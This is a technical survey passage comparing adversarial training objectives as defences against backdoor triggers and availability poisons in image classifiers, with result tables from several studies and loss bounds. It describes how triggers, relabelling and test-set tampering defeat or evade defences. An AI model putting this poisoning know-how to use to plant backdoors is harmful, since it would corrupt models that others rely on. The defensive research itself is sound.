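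The bound would be of limited use even for a faint trigger, since it concerns the loss on clean images, and a backdoored network usually does well on those. A similar argument does cover triggered images, however. Let $T(x)$ be the image $x$ with the trigger added, and suppose the trigger changes no value by more than the training budget $\epsilon$. For an unpoisoned training image $x$ with label $y$,

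$$L(\theta,T(x),y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The inner attack can add the trigger to an ordinary photograph of a cat, and the training step then trains the network to classify it as a cat anyway. Since the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the data, the network trains on many more of these correctly labeled photographs than poisoned images. As with the earlier bounds, this helps only if training lowers the loss on the right-hand side.

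A faint trigger spread over the whole image can nearly fit within the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. In a blended attack, the attacker mixes each image with a fixed picture, for example at 10% opacity. A pixel value of 120 mixed with a trigger value of 200 becomes $0.9\times120+0.1\times200=128$, a change of eight levels. The largest possible change at that opacity is about 25 levels, so a budget of 8/255 covers many of the changes but not all.

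### Gao and colleagues' reply: change what the inner attack may do

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the effect on backdoors depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. Besides PGD-AT, they tested spatial adversarial training, in which the inner attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The budget limits how far this transformation can depart from the identity, which leaves the image unchanged.

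A small spatial shift can alter a sticker much more than a small change in pixel values can. If a black square of a checkerboard sticker moves onto a white one, the pixel values there change by the full 255 levels. Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial perturbations work by distorting the sticker in this way, and their example images show badly damaged stickers. A picture blended faintly over the whole image probably keeps its overall pattern under the same shifts.

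The experiments compared adversarial perturbations with random ones strong enough to lower natural accuracy by about the same amount. The patch attack was BadNets, which pastes a 3×3 checkerboard onto the image, and the blended attack used a Hello Kitty picture as its trigger. All results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Training | Natural accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
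| BadNets | Standard | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| BadNets | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| BadNets | Spatial adversarial training | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended | Standard | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | PGD-AT at 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

Each method fails against the other trigger. The blended attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against spatial adversarial training. PGD-AT made the clean-label BadNets attack more successful as the perturbation budget used in training grew, with the success rate reaching 100% at 12/255. Gao and colleagues' PGD-AT result reproduced the effect Weng and colleagues had found.

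The 2023 journal version extends the tests to six attacks. Gao and colleagues found that spatial training also worked against two other patch attacks, and that PGD-AT worked against a faint sine-wave pattern. However, PGD-AT needed a budget of 12/255 to do so, and natural accuracy fell to about 78%. The WaNet attack, which slightly warps the whole image, failed against either method.

The protection weakens as the attack gets stronger. PGD-AT at 8/255 nearly eliminated the success of blended triggers at up to 15% opacity, but only reduced it at 20%. Spatial training with a moderate budget defended against most dirty-label BadNets attacks but failed against one that poisoned 10% of the data.

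### An unresolved conflict at 16/255

Gao and colleagues call the 2020 findings incomplete because Weng and colleagues ignored the size of the perturbation budget used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised the PGD-AT budget to 16/255, the success rate of clean-label BadNets fell close to zero, but natural accuracy also dropped to about 70%.

The criticism is not quite fair, because the 2020 supplement includes a CIFAR-10 run at 16/255 in which the attack succeeded 100% of the time, with natural accuracy at 62.8%. The two groups got opposite results at the same budget. One used a ResNet-32 and the other a ResNet-18, and their stickers and training schedules may also have differed in ways that matter. If the 5% in the earlier paper means 5% of the target class, the poison rates were the same and would not explain the conflict.

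The conflict matters less to a defender than it might seem, because even on Gao and colleagues' figures, PGD-AT at 16/255 lowers natural accuracy by about 15 points more than spatial training does for the same protection against a patch.

### Combining pixel shifts and pixel changes

A defender rarely knows which trigger to expect. Gao and colleagues therefore propose composite adversarial training (CAT), which applies both kinds of perturbation to every training image:

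1. Find the spatial shift, within its budget, that most raises the loss.
2. Starting from the shifted image, use PGD to find the change in pixel values that raises the loss further.
3. Train the network on the result with the label as given.

The journal version also mixes a little random perturbation into each step. In tests on each perturbation separately, a mix of 90% adversarial and 10% random perturbation recovered one or two points of natural accuracy with little effect on the defence. At 60% adversarial, the defence mostly stopped working.

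The 2022 version tested CAT on CIFAR-10 with small budgets of 2/255 for pixel values and 0.025 for shifts. Across seven attacks, Gao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 2.44%, down from 97.24% without a defence, and no attack exceeded 5.5%. Average natural accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blended attack still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

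That is a large loss of accuracy for a defender who only wants to remove backdoors. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a network after training, kept 88.20% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an average attack success rate of 7.77%, although unlike CAT it needs some clean data. A defender who also wants test-time robustness has more reason to accept the loss, but the CAT comparisons report only natural accuracy and attack success. CAT's pixel budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual 8/255, so its robust accuracy may not match that of ordinary PGD-AT.

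Gao and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the poison against PGD-AT at 8/255. This attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. But the same kind of attack succeeded only 48.68% of the time against standard training, even with poison perturbations of 16/255. Gao and colleagues attribute its failure against PGD-AT to the difficulty of the optimisation, so an attacker with a better optimiser might succeed more often.

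### A-ABL: remove the patches, then train adversarially

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, turn the strength of patch triggers against the attacker. A network that has learned a patch holds on to the target class so firmly that a small adversarial perturbation cannot change its answer. Most clean images have no such protection after standard training. The defence, A-ABL, uses this difference in three stages:

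1. Give a network standard training on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image with a budget of 2/255, and discard the images whose loss stays low. An automatic threshold separates the two groups, so the defender need not know how many images are poisoned.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD-AT at 8/255.

The filter catches patch triggers but misses faint whole-image triggers, which PGD-AT then suppresses. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18. For every attack except the label-consistent one, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training images.

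| Attack | Trigger | Poison left after filtering | Success, PGD-AT alone | Success, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.13% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | Patch | 0.06% | 100.00% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent | Patch, correct labels | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| IAB | Stripe that varies by image | 0.32% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended | Faint picture | 10.04% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | Faint pattern that varies by image | 10.49% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
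| WaNet | Warping | 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

The results for PGD-AT alone independently support Gao and colleagues' distinction. The split is just as sharp on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, with one exception: the label-consistent attack succeeded 69.59% of the time on traffic signs.

The filter has very little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, A-ABL averaged 82.90% natural accuracy and 47.15% under ten-step PGD, compared with 83.42% and 46.65% for PGD-AT on the unfiltered data. On traffic signs, it lost between one and two points on both measures. To defeat both stages, an attacker would need a trigger fragile enough to pass the filter at 2/255 but strong enough to survive training at 8/255.

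In one of the IAB results, PGD-AT also makes a strong trigger harder to plant. After filtering, only 0.32% of the remaining images were poisoned, yet standard training on them still produced a backdoor that worked 99.93% of the time. With PGD-AT on the same kind of filtered set, the backdoor worked 6.88% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger also report that PGD-AT resists patches better when the poison rate is low.

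That seems to conflict with the 88.9% success that Weng and colleagues measured at a 1% poison rate. The difference may come from the labels. Weng and colleagues add the sticker to images that already fit their labels, so a network can learn the sticker without contradicting the rest of the data. IAB relabels its poisoned images so that they no longer fit. An adversarially trained network has trouble fitting even correctly labelled images, so it may ignore a few that contradict the rest.

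Comparisons with rival defences are less dependable than these results. Anti-backdoor learning is an earlier defence that isolates suspicious images and then makes the model unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate against it was 61.16% in Gao and colleagues' tests and 11.23% in Zhao and Wressnegger's. The two studies used different attacks and poison rates, and Gao and colleagues also changed one of the defence's settings.

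### Using a network's own adversarial examples to erase a backdoor

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, perturbed clean images to make a backdoored network misclassify them, without aiming for any particular class. The network assigned more than 40% of these adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class, whereas a clean network's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes. The adversarial examples also produced internal features close to those of triggered images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the average distance between the two sets of features was 0.97, compared with 2.09 between the features of the backdoored network's adversarial examples and those of a clean network's.

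They support the observation with a theorem about linear classifiers. Let $P$ be an additive trigger, $\ell$ the number of poisoned images, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the clean data can be separated. Under their assumptions, the share of the adversarial perturbation $r$ that points along the trigger satisfies

$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}},\qquad a=(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2,\quad b=\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}.$$

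Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the theorem guarantees less than that. However large $\ell|P|^2$ becomes, the right-hand side stays below about 0.38, which allows an angle of more than 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. An overlap of 0.38 would still be far above chance, since two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically overlap by about 0.02.

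If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, training on them with their correct labels should teach the network to ignore the trigger. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on adversarial examples made from a clean set about 5% the size of the training data, then on the unperturbed images to restore accuracy. The BadNets attack's success rate fell from 100% to 1.09%, while natural accuracy fell only from 94.67% to 94.20%.

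Their full method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), does not require a data set guaranteed to be clean. It repeats the fine-tuning on a small, possibly poisoned sample, averages the successive networks, and removes images on which the original and repaired networks disagree. It then trains the network to unlearn the removed images. On CIFAR-10, PUD reduced the attack success rate to 1.44% for BadNets and 0.76% for WaNet.

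Fine-tuning with adversarial examples erases a patch backdoor here, while PGD-AT leaves it at 100%, likely because the training data differ. During PGD-AT on a poisoned dataset, the network is trained on stickers paired with the target label in every epoch, so it keeps relearning the association. Clean or mostly cleaned fine-tuning images contain few or none of these pairs. The results therefore show that adversarial examples can help remove a backdoor, but not that they can prevent one.

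Niu and colleagues also report that robustness to adversarial examples increases as PUD proceeds and becomes comparable to that of advanced defences. They tested this with PGD-based attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack.

### Repeated mislabelled images in a kernel model

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses a dirty-label backdoor mathematically. He uses kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts by comparing a new input with every training example, and which he treats as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisoned examples, all close to a point $\zeta$ and all with the target label $y_t$. If these examples dominate the prediction near a triggered test input $x_0$, they shift it by

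$$\Delta f(x_0)=k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+m},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty, and $k$ measures similarity on a scale where identical inputs score 1. The effect grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off. With $n\lambda=10$, ten copies achieve half of the largest possible shift and 90 copies achieve nine tenths.

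Some defences look for backdoors by searching for directions in which a small change to the input has an unusually large effect. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale $\ell$, the squared slope that the poison creates at $x_0$ is

$$\|\nabla_x f(x_0)\|^2=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\big(\Delta f(x_0)\big)^2,\qquad r=\|x_0-\zeta\|.$$

With $\ell=1$, $y_t=1$ and 90 copies, the shift is 0.55 and the squared slope is 0.30 at a distance of $r=1$. At $r=0.1$, the shift rises to 0.90 and the squared slope drops to 0.008. A triggered input that is nearly identical to the poisoned examples is therefore both more effective and much harder to detect.

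The internal features of deep networks seem to come close to this situation. In a CIFAR-10 network trained on data with 1% poison, adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes cut their distance from the target class's average to between a fifth and a third of what it was.

As a defence, Granziol adds the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, weighted by $\kappa$, to the training objective. This is related to adversarial training, because for a small $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$ the worst-case loss is approximately

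$$L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_2.$$

Adversarial training approximately penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, rather than its square. This approximation holds only for small perturbations, so results for gradient penalties carry over only loosely to PGD-AT at 8/255.

Granziol proves that a larger $\kappa$ reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data, and calls the resulting trade-off between safety and efficacy unavoidable. The theorem concerns errors on training data, which need not translate into errors on new data. In his experiments, however, natural accuracy did fall. With 2% of the images poisoned and ordinary data augmentation, a deep residual network gave these results:

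| Penalty $\kappa$ | Epochs | Natural accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

The last row is almost the same as the second, so training five times as long with a stronger penalty improved the trade-off only slightly. Granziol's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning is too strong, because the attack still succeeded 6.63% of the time at the method's best setting here.

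The trigger in these runs was a small L-shaped mark. Its success rate stayed high under moderate penalties and collapsed only when natural accuracy dropped to 75%. Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse with BadNets at 16/255. Strong enough smoothing may stop a network from learning even a visible patch, but at that strength it also stops the network from learning some of what it needs to classify clean images.

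### Where the results agree

Most of the conflict between Weng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues disappears when one compares the same trigger under the same training perturbation. The CIFAR-10 results line up as follows:

| Trigger | Training perturbation | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with correct labels | Pixel changes of 8/255 to 12/255 | Success rises to about 100% (Weng and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) |
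| Patch with changed labels, 10% poisoned | Pixel changes of 8/255 | Success stays at about 100% (Zhao and Wressnegger) |
| Patch, low poison rate | Spatial shifts | Success falls to a few percent (Gao and colleagues) |
| Faint blended picture | Pixel changes of 4/255 to 8/255 | Success falls to 3–5% (Gao and colleagues; Zhao and Wressnegger) |
| Faint blended picture | Spatial shifts | Success stays at about 80% (Gao and colleagues) |

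The watermark in the 2020 paper may be an exception, because PGD-AT raised its success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%. It would fit the pattern if it changes pixel values by much more than the training budget, as a clearly visible watermark would.

Both groups' results therefore indicate that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the attack. At the usual budget of 8/255, PGD-AT suppresses triggers that its inner attack can largely cancel. It gives no protection against a patch planted with many poisoned examples, and it makes a weak clean-label patch considerably more effective.

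## Whether the choice of objective changes the outcome

Most results on poisoned data so far come from PGD-AT. TRADES, MART, FAT and GAIRAT treat the stored image differently, so the same poison might do more damage under some objectives than others. The comparisons are scattered, with FAT and GAIRAT tested on one set of poisons and TRADES and MART on others. In these tests, switching objectives usually changes accuracy by a few points, while the poisoning method and the defender's training budget can change it by tens of points.

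### Which objectives keep the 2021 guarantee

Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that the loss on a clean image cannot exceed the highest loss within the training budget around its poisoned version. PGD-AT trains on that highest loss, as approximated by PGD. The other four objectives use different losses, so whether they keep the guarantee has to be inferred from their formulas. The following inferences assume correct labels, an exact inner attack and a training budget at least as large as the poison budget.

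The guarantee holds in full for MART. Its loss is the PGD-AT loss plus terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as the loss on the clean image.

For FAT, a weaker bound holds, which limits the share of clean training images that the network mislabels but not the average loss on them. If the network mislabels a clean image, some permitted perturbation of the stored image also fools it, so FAT trains on an image to which the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. The loss on that image is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The share of clean training images that the network mislabels is therefore at most the average FAT loss divided by $\ln 2$.

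TRADES has a similar guarantee with a different constant. For $\beta=6$, the argument takes three steps:

1. If the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half on the stored image, the first term of the loss is already at least 0.69.
2. Otherwise, call that probability $p$. The network mislabels the clean image, so the probability there is at most one half. The inner attack could choose the clean image, which makes the KL divergence at least $\ln2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$.
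3. The total loss is then at least

$$-\ln p+6\big(\ln2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big),$$

which is smallest near $p=0.57$, where it equals 0.62.

GAIRAT loses the guarantee because of how it weights images. With ten attack steps and $\lambda=-1$, an image that the network first misclassifies at the ninth step gets a weight of about 0.00005 before rescaling. The network could mislabel the clean version of that image with almost no increase in the loss.

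These bounds are too loose to predict accuracy. An average TRADES loss of 1.49, as in the earlier three-class example, would give a limit above 100%. But the bounds do show that the argument for adversarial training still holds for TRADES and FAT, even though TRADES trains directly on the poisoned image and FAT stops its attack early.

### How a poison changes each loss

Consider an image with an error-minimising poison and only two possible classes. One network relies on the poison. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the stored image and 0.60 after the inner attack has removed the poison. A second network ignores the poison and gives 0.60 in both cases. Their losses are:

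| Objective | Network that relies on the poison | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| MART, $\beta=5$ | 1.10 | 1.02 |

PGD-AT does not distinguish between the network that relies on the poison and the one that does not, because it uses only the prediction after the attack. TRADES can favour either one, depending on $\beta$. Relying on the poison lowers its cross-entropy term by 0.46 and raises the KL divergence by 0.33, so the total loss rises if $\beta$ is above about 1.4. TRADES therefore discourages reliance on any poison that the inner attack can remove when $\beta$ is 6, a common setting, but encourages it when $\beta$ is 1.

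MART multiplies the same KL divergence by one minus the network's confidence in the label, measured on the stored image. An error-minimising poison raises that confidence, here to 0.95, so the factor is 0.05 and the penalty on the poison falls from 1.66 to 0.08.

Error-maximising poisons have the opposite effect on these weights. A network that has not yet learned the poison assigns the stored image to the wrong class. MART's factor is then close to 1, GAIRAT gives the image its maximum weight, and FAT with $\tau=0$ trains on the image as stored. If these effects matter in practice, FAT and GAIRAT should perform better against error-minimising poisons than against error-maximising ones.

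### FAT and GAIRAT on six availability poisons

Tao and colleagues chose FAT and GAIRAT for their 2021 experiments because they were the most effective variants of their kinds on RobustBench at the time. They trained both on the same six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 that they used for PGD-AT, with a limit of 8/255. The table gives natural accuracy, with the change from each objective's clean score in brackets.

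| Training data | PGD-AT | FAT | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.18% | 87.43% | 81.90% |
| L2C | 82.84% (−2.34) | 85.51% (−1.92) | 79.96% (−1.94) |
| P1, error-maximising | 84.18% (−1.00) | 86.05% (−1.38) | 79.61% (−2.29) |
| P2, error-minimising | 86.74% (+1.56) | 88.98% (+1.55) | 82.68% (+0.78) |
| P3, error-maximising, one pattern per class | 86.37% (+1.19) | 84.39% (−3.04) | 82.05% (+0.15) |
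| P4, error-minimising, one pattern per class | 83.18% (−2.00) | 84.22% (−3.21) | 82.81% (+0.91) |
| P5, random, one pattern per class | 84.57% (−0.61) | 87.78% (+0.35) | 82.28% (+0.38) |

FAT scored highest on five of the six poisons. Tao and colleagues suggest it may do so because it minimises a tighter bound on the adversarial risk. A simpler explanation is that FAT also leads on clean data, by 2.25 points over PGD-AT. Its lead shrinks to an average of 1.5 points on the poisoned sets. Poisoning lowered FAT's score by an average of 1.3 points from its clean score, compared with 0.5 for PGD-AT and 0.3 for GAIRAT.

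Most of these changes are too small to interpret. In the 2022 paper on stability attacks, the standard deviation of natural accuracy across PGD-AT runs was 0.71 points. If the same holds here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about one point. FAT's drops in accuracy on P3 and P4 are three times that and are probably real. Early stopping could explain them, since the network trains on many unmodified stored images early on and could learn a pattern shared by a whole class. But P5 also uses one pattern per class, and it didn't lower FAT's accuracy.

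The results weakly support the prediction about the direction of the poison. FAT averaged 85.2% on the two error-maximising poisons and 86.6% on the two error-minimising ones. GAIRAT averaged 80.8% and 82.7%, respectively. PGD-AT, which has neither an early stop nor weights, showed no such gap, averaging 85.3% and 85.0%. The gaps for FAT and GAIRAT are two to three times what chance would typically produce, but they are based on only four poisons.

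The comparison covers only natural accuracy. GAIRAT's low natural accuracy is part of its trade-off with robustness, so ranking last here doesn't make it the worst choice for a defender who expects test-time attacks.

### TRADES and PGD-AT on three poisoned datasets

The direct term in TRADES is the most obvious reason to worry that it would do worse than PGD-AT on poisoned data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) report a relevant test in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, a paper mainly about a different problem. They poisoned the training images to maximise the error on clean test data. Standard training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached only 11.13% natural accuracy. They then trained a ResNet-18 with each objective on clean and poisoned data, five times each, with the usual TRADES weight of 6. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at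 8/255.

| Dataset | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, poisoned | TRADES, clean | TRADES, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.08% / 51.98% | 82.65% / 51.34% | 81.05% / 53.32% | 80.01% / 52.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.19% / 28.21% | 57.32% / 27.85% | 57.27% / 30.00% | 56.29% / 29.41% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.23% / 22.03% | 45.14% / 21.69% | 47.86% / 22.03% | 46.38% / 21.41% |

The direct term did no visible harm. TRADES lost 1.0 to 1.5 points of natural accuracy, and PGD-AT lost 1.4 to 2.1. On all three datasets, TRADES lost less natural accuracy than PGD-AT and slightly more robust accuracy. But the two objectives' drops in accuracy never differ by more than 0.9 points, and with five runs per score, chance alone could easily produce differences of around 0.6. Chance would also put the differences in the same direction on all three datasets one time in four.

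Poisoning did not change the usual trade-off between the objectives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PGD-AT still had higher natural accuracy, and TRADES still had higher robust accuracy. These results give a defender who prefers one of them on clean data no reason to switch when the data might be poisoned in this way.

### Mistakes that a tampered test set can hide

*False Friends* mainly studies an attacker who perturbs test images to make a bad model look good. For each image the model misclassifies, the attacker looks for a perturbation of up to 8/255 that makes the model classify it correctly. Defenders usually detect availability poisoning by low accuracy on test images, and this check fails if the poisoner can also alter those images. The standard network that scored 11.13% on clean CIFAR-10 test images scored 100% on the altered ones.

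Adversarial training makes this harder, and here the choice of objective has a clearer effect. Tao and colleagues define the stability risk as the share of images whose predicted label some permitted perturbation can change. It has two parts:

- images the network gets right but a perturbation can make it get wrong;
- images the network gets wrong but a perturbation can move to another answer, which may be the correct one.

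PGD-AT defends only against harmful perturbations. The KL term in TRADES penalises any change in the prediction, even when the original prediction is wrong, so TRADES should also make it harder for a perturbation to hide a model's mistake by turning a wrong prediction into a correct one.

On poisoned CIFAR-10, the altered images raised the PGD-AT network's accuracy from 82.65% to 96.20%, hiding 78% of its mistakes. They raised the TRADES network's accuracy from 80.01% to 94.64%, hiding 73%. On CIFAR-100, they hid 61% of mistakes for PGD-AT and 58% for TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES had the larger share of hidden mistakes, at 51% compared with 43% for PGD-AT. Tao and colleagues saw the same reversal on clean Tiny-ImageNet data and attribute it to the TRADES weight of 6, which they consider too small for that dataset.

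They also propose a variant of TRADES, called THRM, whose inner attack looks for the perturbation that most helps the network. Networks trained on clean data with THRM let an attacker hide fewer mistakes than those trained with TRADES, at the same natural accuracy. Even against these methods, an attacker could hide many mistakes, so a defender needs test images that the poisoner could not access.

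### Three objectives against the stability poison

The poisons above barely affect robust accuracy under PGD-AT, but the stability poison of 2022 does lower it. Tao and colleagues also used that poison on TRADES and MART, and all three objectives did poorly at the usual training budget of 8/255. The table shows PGD-AT at that budget and each objective at the larger budget that gave it the best robust accuracy. C&W is the Carlini–Wagner loss optimised with 100 steps of PGD, and the test limit is always 8/255.

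| Objective | Training budget | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% | 38.58% | 35.44% |
| PGD-AT | 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 50.36% | 48.63% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 79.63% | 51.77% | 48.68% | 47.83% |
| MART | 14/255 | 77.29% | 53.82% | 49.03% | 47.67% |

Under AutoAttack, the three repaired networks are within one point of each other. PGD-AT runs on clean data had a standard deviation of 0.62 points under the same attack, so the gap between the best and worst networks is only one to two times the typical variation between runs. By comparison, raising the PGD-AT budget from 8/255 to 14/255 gained 13 points.

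The ranking also depends on the attack used for evaluation. On this poison, MART ranks first under PGD-20 and last under AutoAttack, because its score falls by 6.2 points between the two, compared with 4.3 for PGD-AT and 3.9 for TRADES. The search for the best budget also used PGD-20, so it may have selected a budget for MART at which the PGD-20 score overstates robustness.

MART's low natural accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it is 2.7 points below PGD-AT's at the same budget and MART also has the lowest clean score of the three in the ADVIN experiments. The deficit seems to come from the objective rather than the poison. Measuring how much TRADES and MART each lost to the poison would require clean runs of both in the same setup, but the comparison includes a clean run only for PGD-AT.

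One feature of the TRADES formula might explain why it needed a smaller budget. For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. When that change is small, the TRADES penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label on the stored image. The weight $\beta$ and the squared budget appear as a product, so raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 6 to 13.5. PGD-AT has no such second setting.

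This suggests that a defender could partly repair TRADES by increasing $\beta$ and leaving the budget at 8/255, but the experiment did not include this setting. The approximation is also least reliable at 16/255, the distance that the general guarantee of robustness has to cover, because in a deep network a penalty that covers changes of 8/255 may not control what happens at larger distances.

### ADVIN: the attacker's objective matters more than the defender's

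ADVIN, the poison that pushes each class towards one fixed wrong class, nearly eliminates PGD-AT's robustness when it can change pixels by 32/255 and the training budget is 8/255. Wang and colleagues tested whether TRADES or MART would hold up better, and also varied the objective that the attacker uses to train the reference model. In the table, each row is a poison and each column is a victim. The cells give natural accuracy followed by PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10.

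| Objective used to make the poison | PGD-AT victim | MART victim | TRADES victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 85.14% / 51.71% | 81.78% / 55.56% | 82.44% / 55.12% |
| PGD-AT | 56.52% / 0.57% | 56.40% / 0.68% | 56.51% / 1.66% |
| MART | 52.83% / 7.05% | 50.20% / 7.54% | 53.44% / 11.73% |
| TRADES | 44.87% / 1.49% | 41.99% / 1.61% | 46.18% / 3.90% |

The defender's choice of objective made almost no difference against the standard version of ADVIN (second row). All three networks reached about 56% natural accuracy but less than 2% accuracy under PGD-20. The defender cannot avoid the attack's effect by using an objective that the attacker did not plan for.

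The attacker's choice of objective changed natural accuracy by 10 to 14 points, while the victim's choice changed it by at most 4.2 points. A reference model trained with TRADES produced the poison that reduced natural accuracy the most, even for victims that used PGD-AT. Poison from a PGD-AT reference model, which Wang and colleagues use by default, reduced robust accuracy the most.

TRADES victims had the highest robust accuracy against all three poisons, beating the next best by 1.0, 4.2 and 2.3 points. This fits the idea that the KL term in TRADES discourages reliance on the poison, and the 4.2-point margin looks too large for chance, but it is still weak evidence for that mechanism. The poison budget here is four times the training budget, so the inner attack cannot remove the poison as it does in the two-network example. A network with 11.73% accuracy under PGD-20 is also of little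 use to anyone who needs robustness.

Other choices in the same paper had larger effects than changing the victim's objective. The attack was weaker when ADVIN's alternating procedure stopped at a 90% success rate on the reference model instead of 99%, and PGD-AT kept 64.21% natural and 8.44% robust accuracy. ADVIN also did less damage to a VGG-11 network trained with PGD-AT, which lost 12 points of natural accuracy, from 79.05% to 67.34%, while the ResNet-18 lost 29.

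The training budget has a larger effect than the objective. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested PGD-AT against ten poisons at four training budgets. On GUE, a poison derived from a game-theoretic model of attacker and defender, PGD-AT reached 17.66% natural accuracy at a budget of 2/255, 71.21% at 4/255 and 86.54% at 6/255. No change of objective in the comparisons above made nearly as large a difference. A defender with limited computing time would learn more from trying a second training budget than a second objective.

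### Random and deliberately chosen label errors

All these poisons leave the labels correct, and the 2021 proof depends on that. If a fraction $q$ of the training labels is wrong, the proof still applies to the correctly labeled images, so the natural error on the clean training images is at most the robust error on the poisoned data plus $q$. With 10% of the labels wrong and a robust error of 50%, the guaranteed natural accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

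How much harm wrong labels do depends heavily on whether they are random or chosen by an attacker. Suppose 45% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, each true class keeps 55% of its labels, and the other nine classes get 5% each. The correct label is still by far the most common, so a network that learns the general pattern will predict it. If an attacker moves all the wrong labels in a class to a single other class, the split is 55% to 45%, and mislabeling just over 5% more of the class would make the wrong label the most common.

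An attacker can do better by also choosing which images to relabel. Relabelling every image in a recognisable group that makes up 1% of the data gives the network a consistent rule to learn. A dirty-label backdoor creates such a group by adding a trigger to the images it relabels. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, PGD-AT did nothing to stop one such backdoor, the BadNets patch.

Random label errors seem to be different. The False Friends paper includes a version of CIFAR-10 with random labels, and a ResNet-18 given standard training on it scored 9.8% on clean test images, no better than guessing. Tao and colleagues left this dataset out of their adversarial training experiments, partly because adversarial training has difficulty fitting random labels, for which they cite *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2021). The difficulty makes sense, since the network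 would have to give the same arbitrary answer everywhere within the perturbation budget around each image.

That difficulty could protect a network when only some labels are wrong, because the network may learn the correct majority without fitting the errors. Tao and colleagues (2021) mention that other researchers have found that adversarial training improves robustness to noisy labels. The difficulty doesn't help when all the labels are random, because there is no correct majority to learn.

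The five objectives should differ more on wrong labels than on perturbed images, because several of them give extra attention to images the network gets wrong. The formulas cannot tell a difficult image from a mislabelled one. Suppose the network correctly recognises a cat that the dataset labels "dog":

- PGD-AT perturbs the image to make "dog" less likely, then trains the network to answer "dog" anyway.
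- TRADES uses the wrong label only in its first term. The KL term keeps the prediction stable whatever the label is.
- MART adds a term that pushes down the strongest competing class, which here is the correct one. Its KL factor is also close to 1.
- FAT with $\tau=0$ treats the image as already misclassified and trains on it without a perturbation.
- GAIRAT counts zero attack steps and gives the image its maximum weight.

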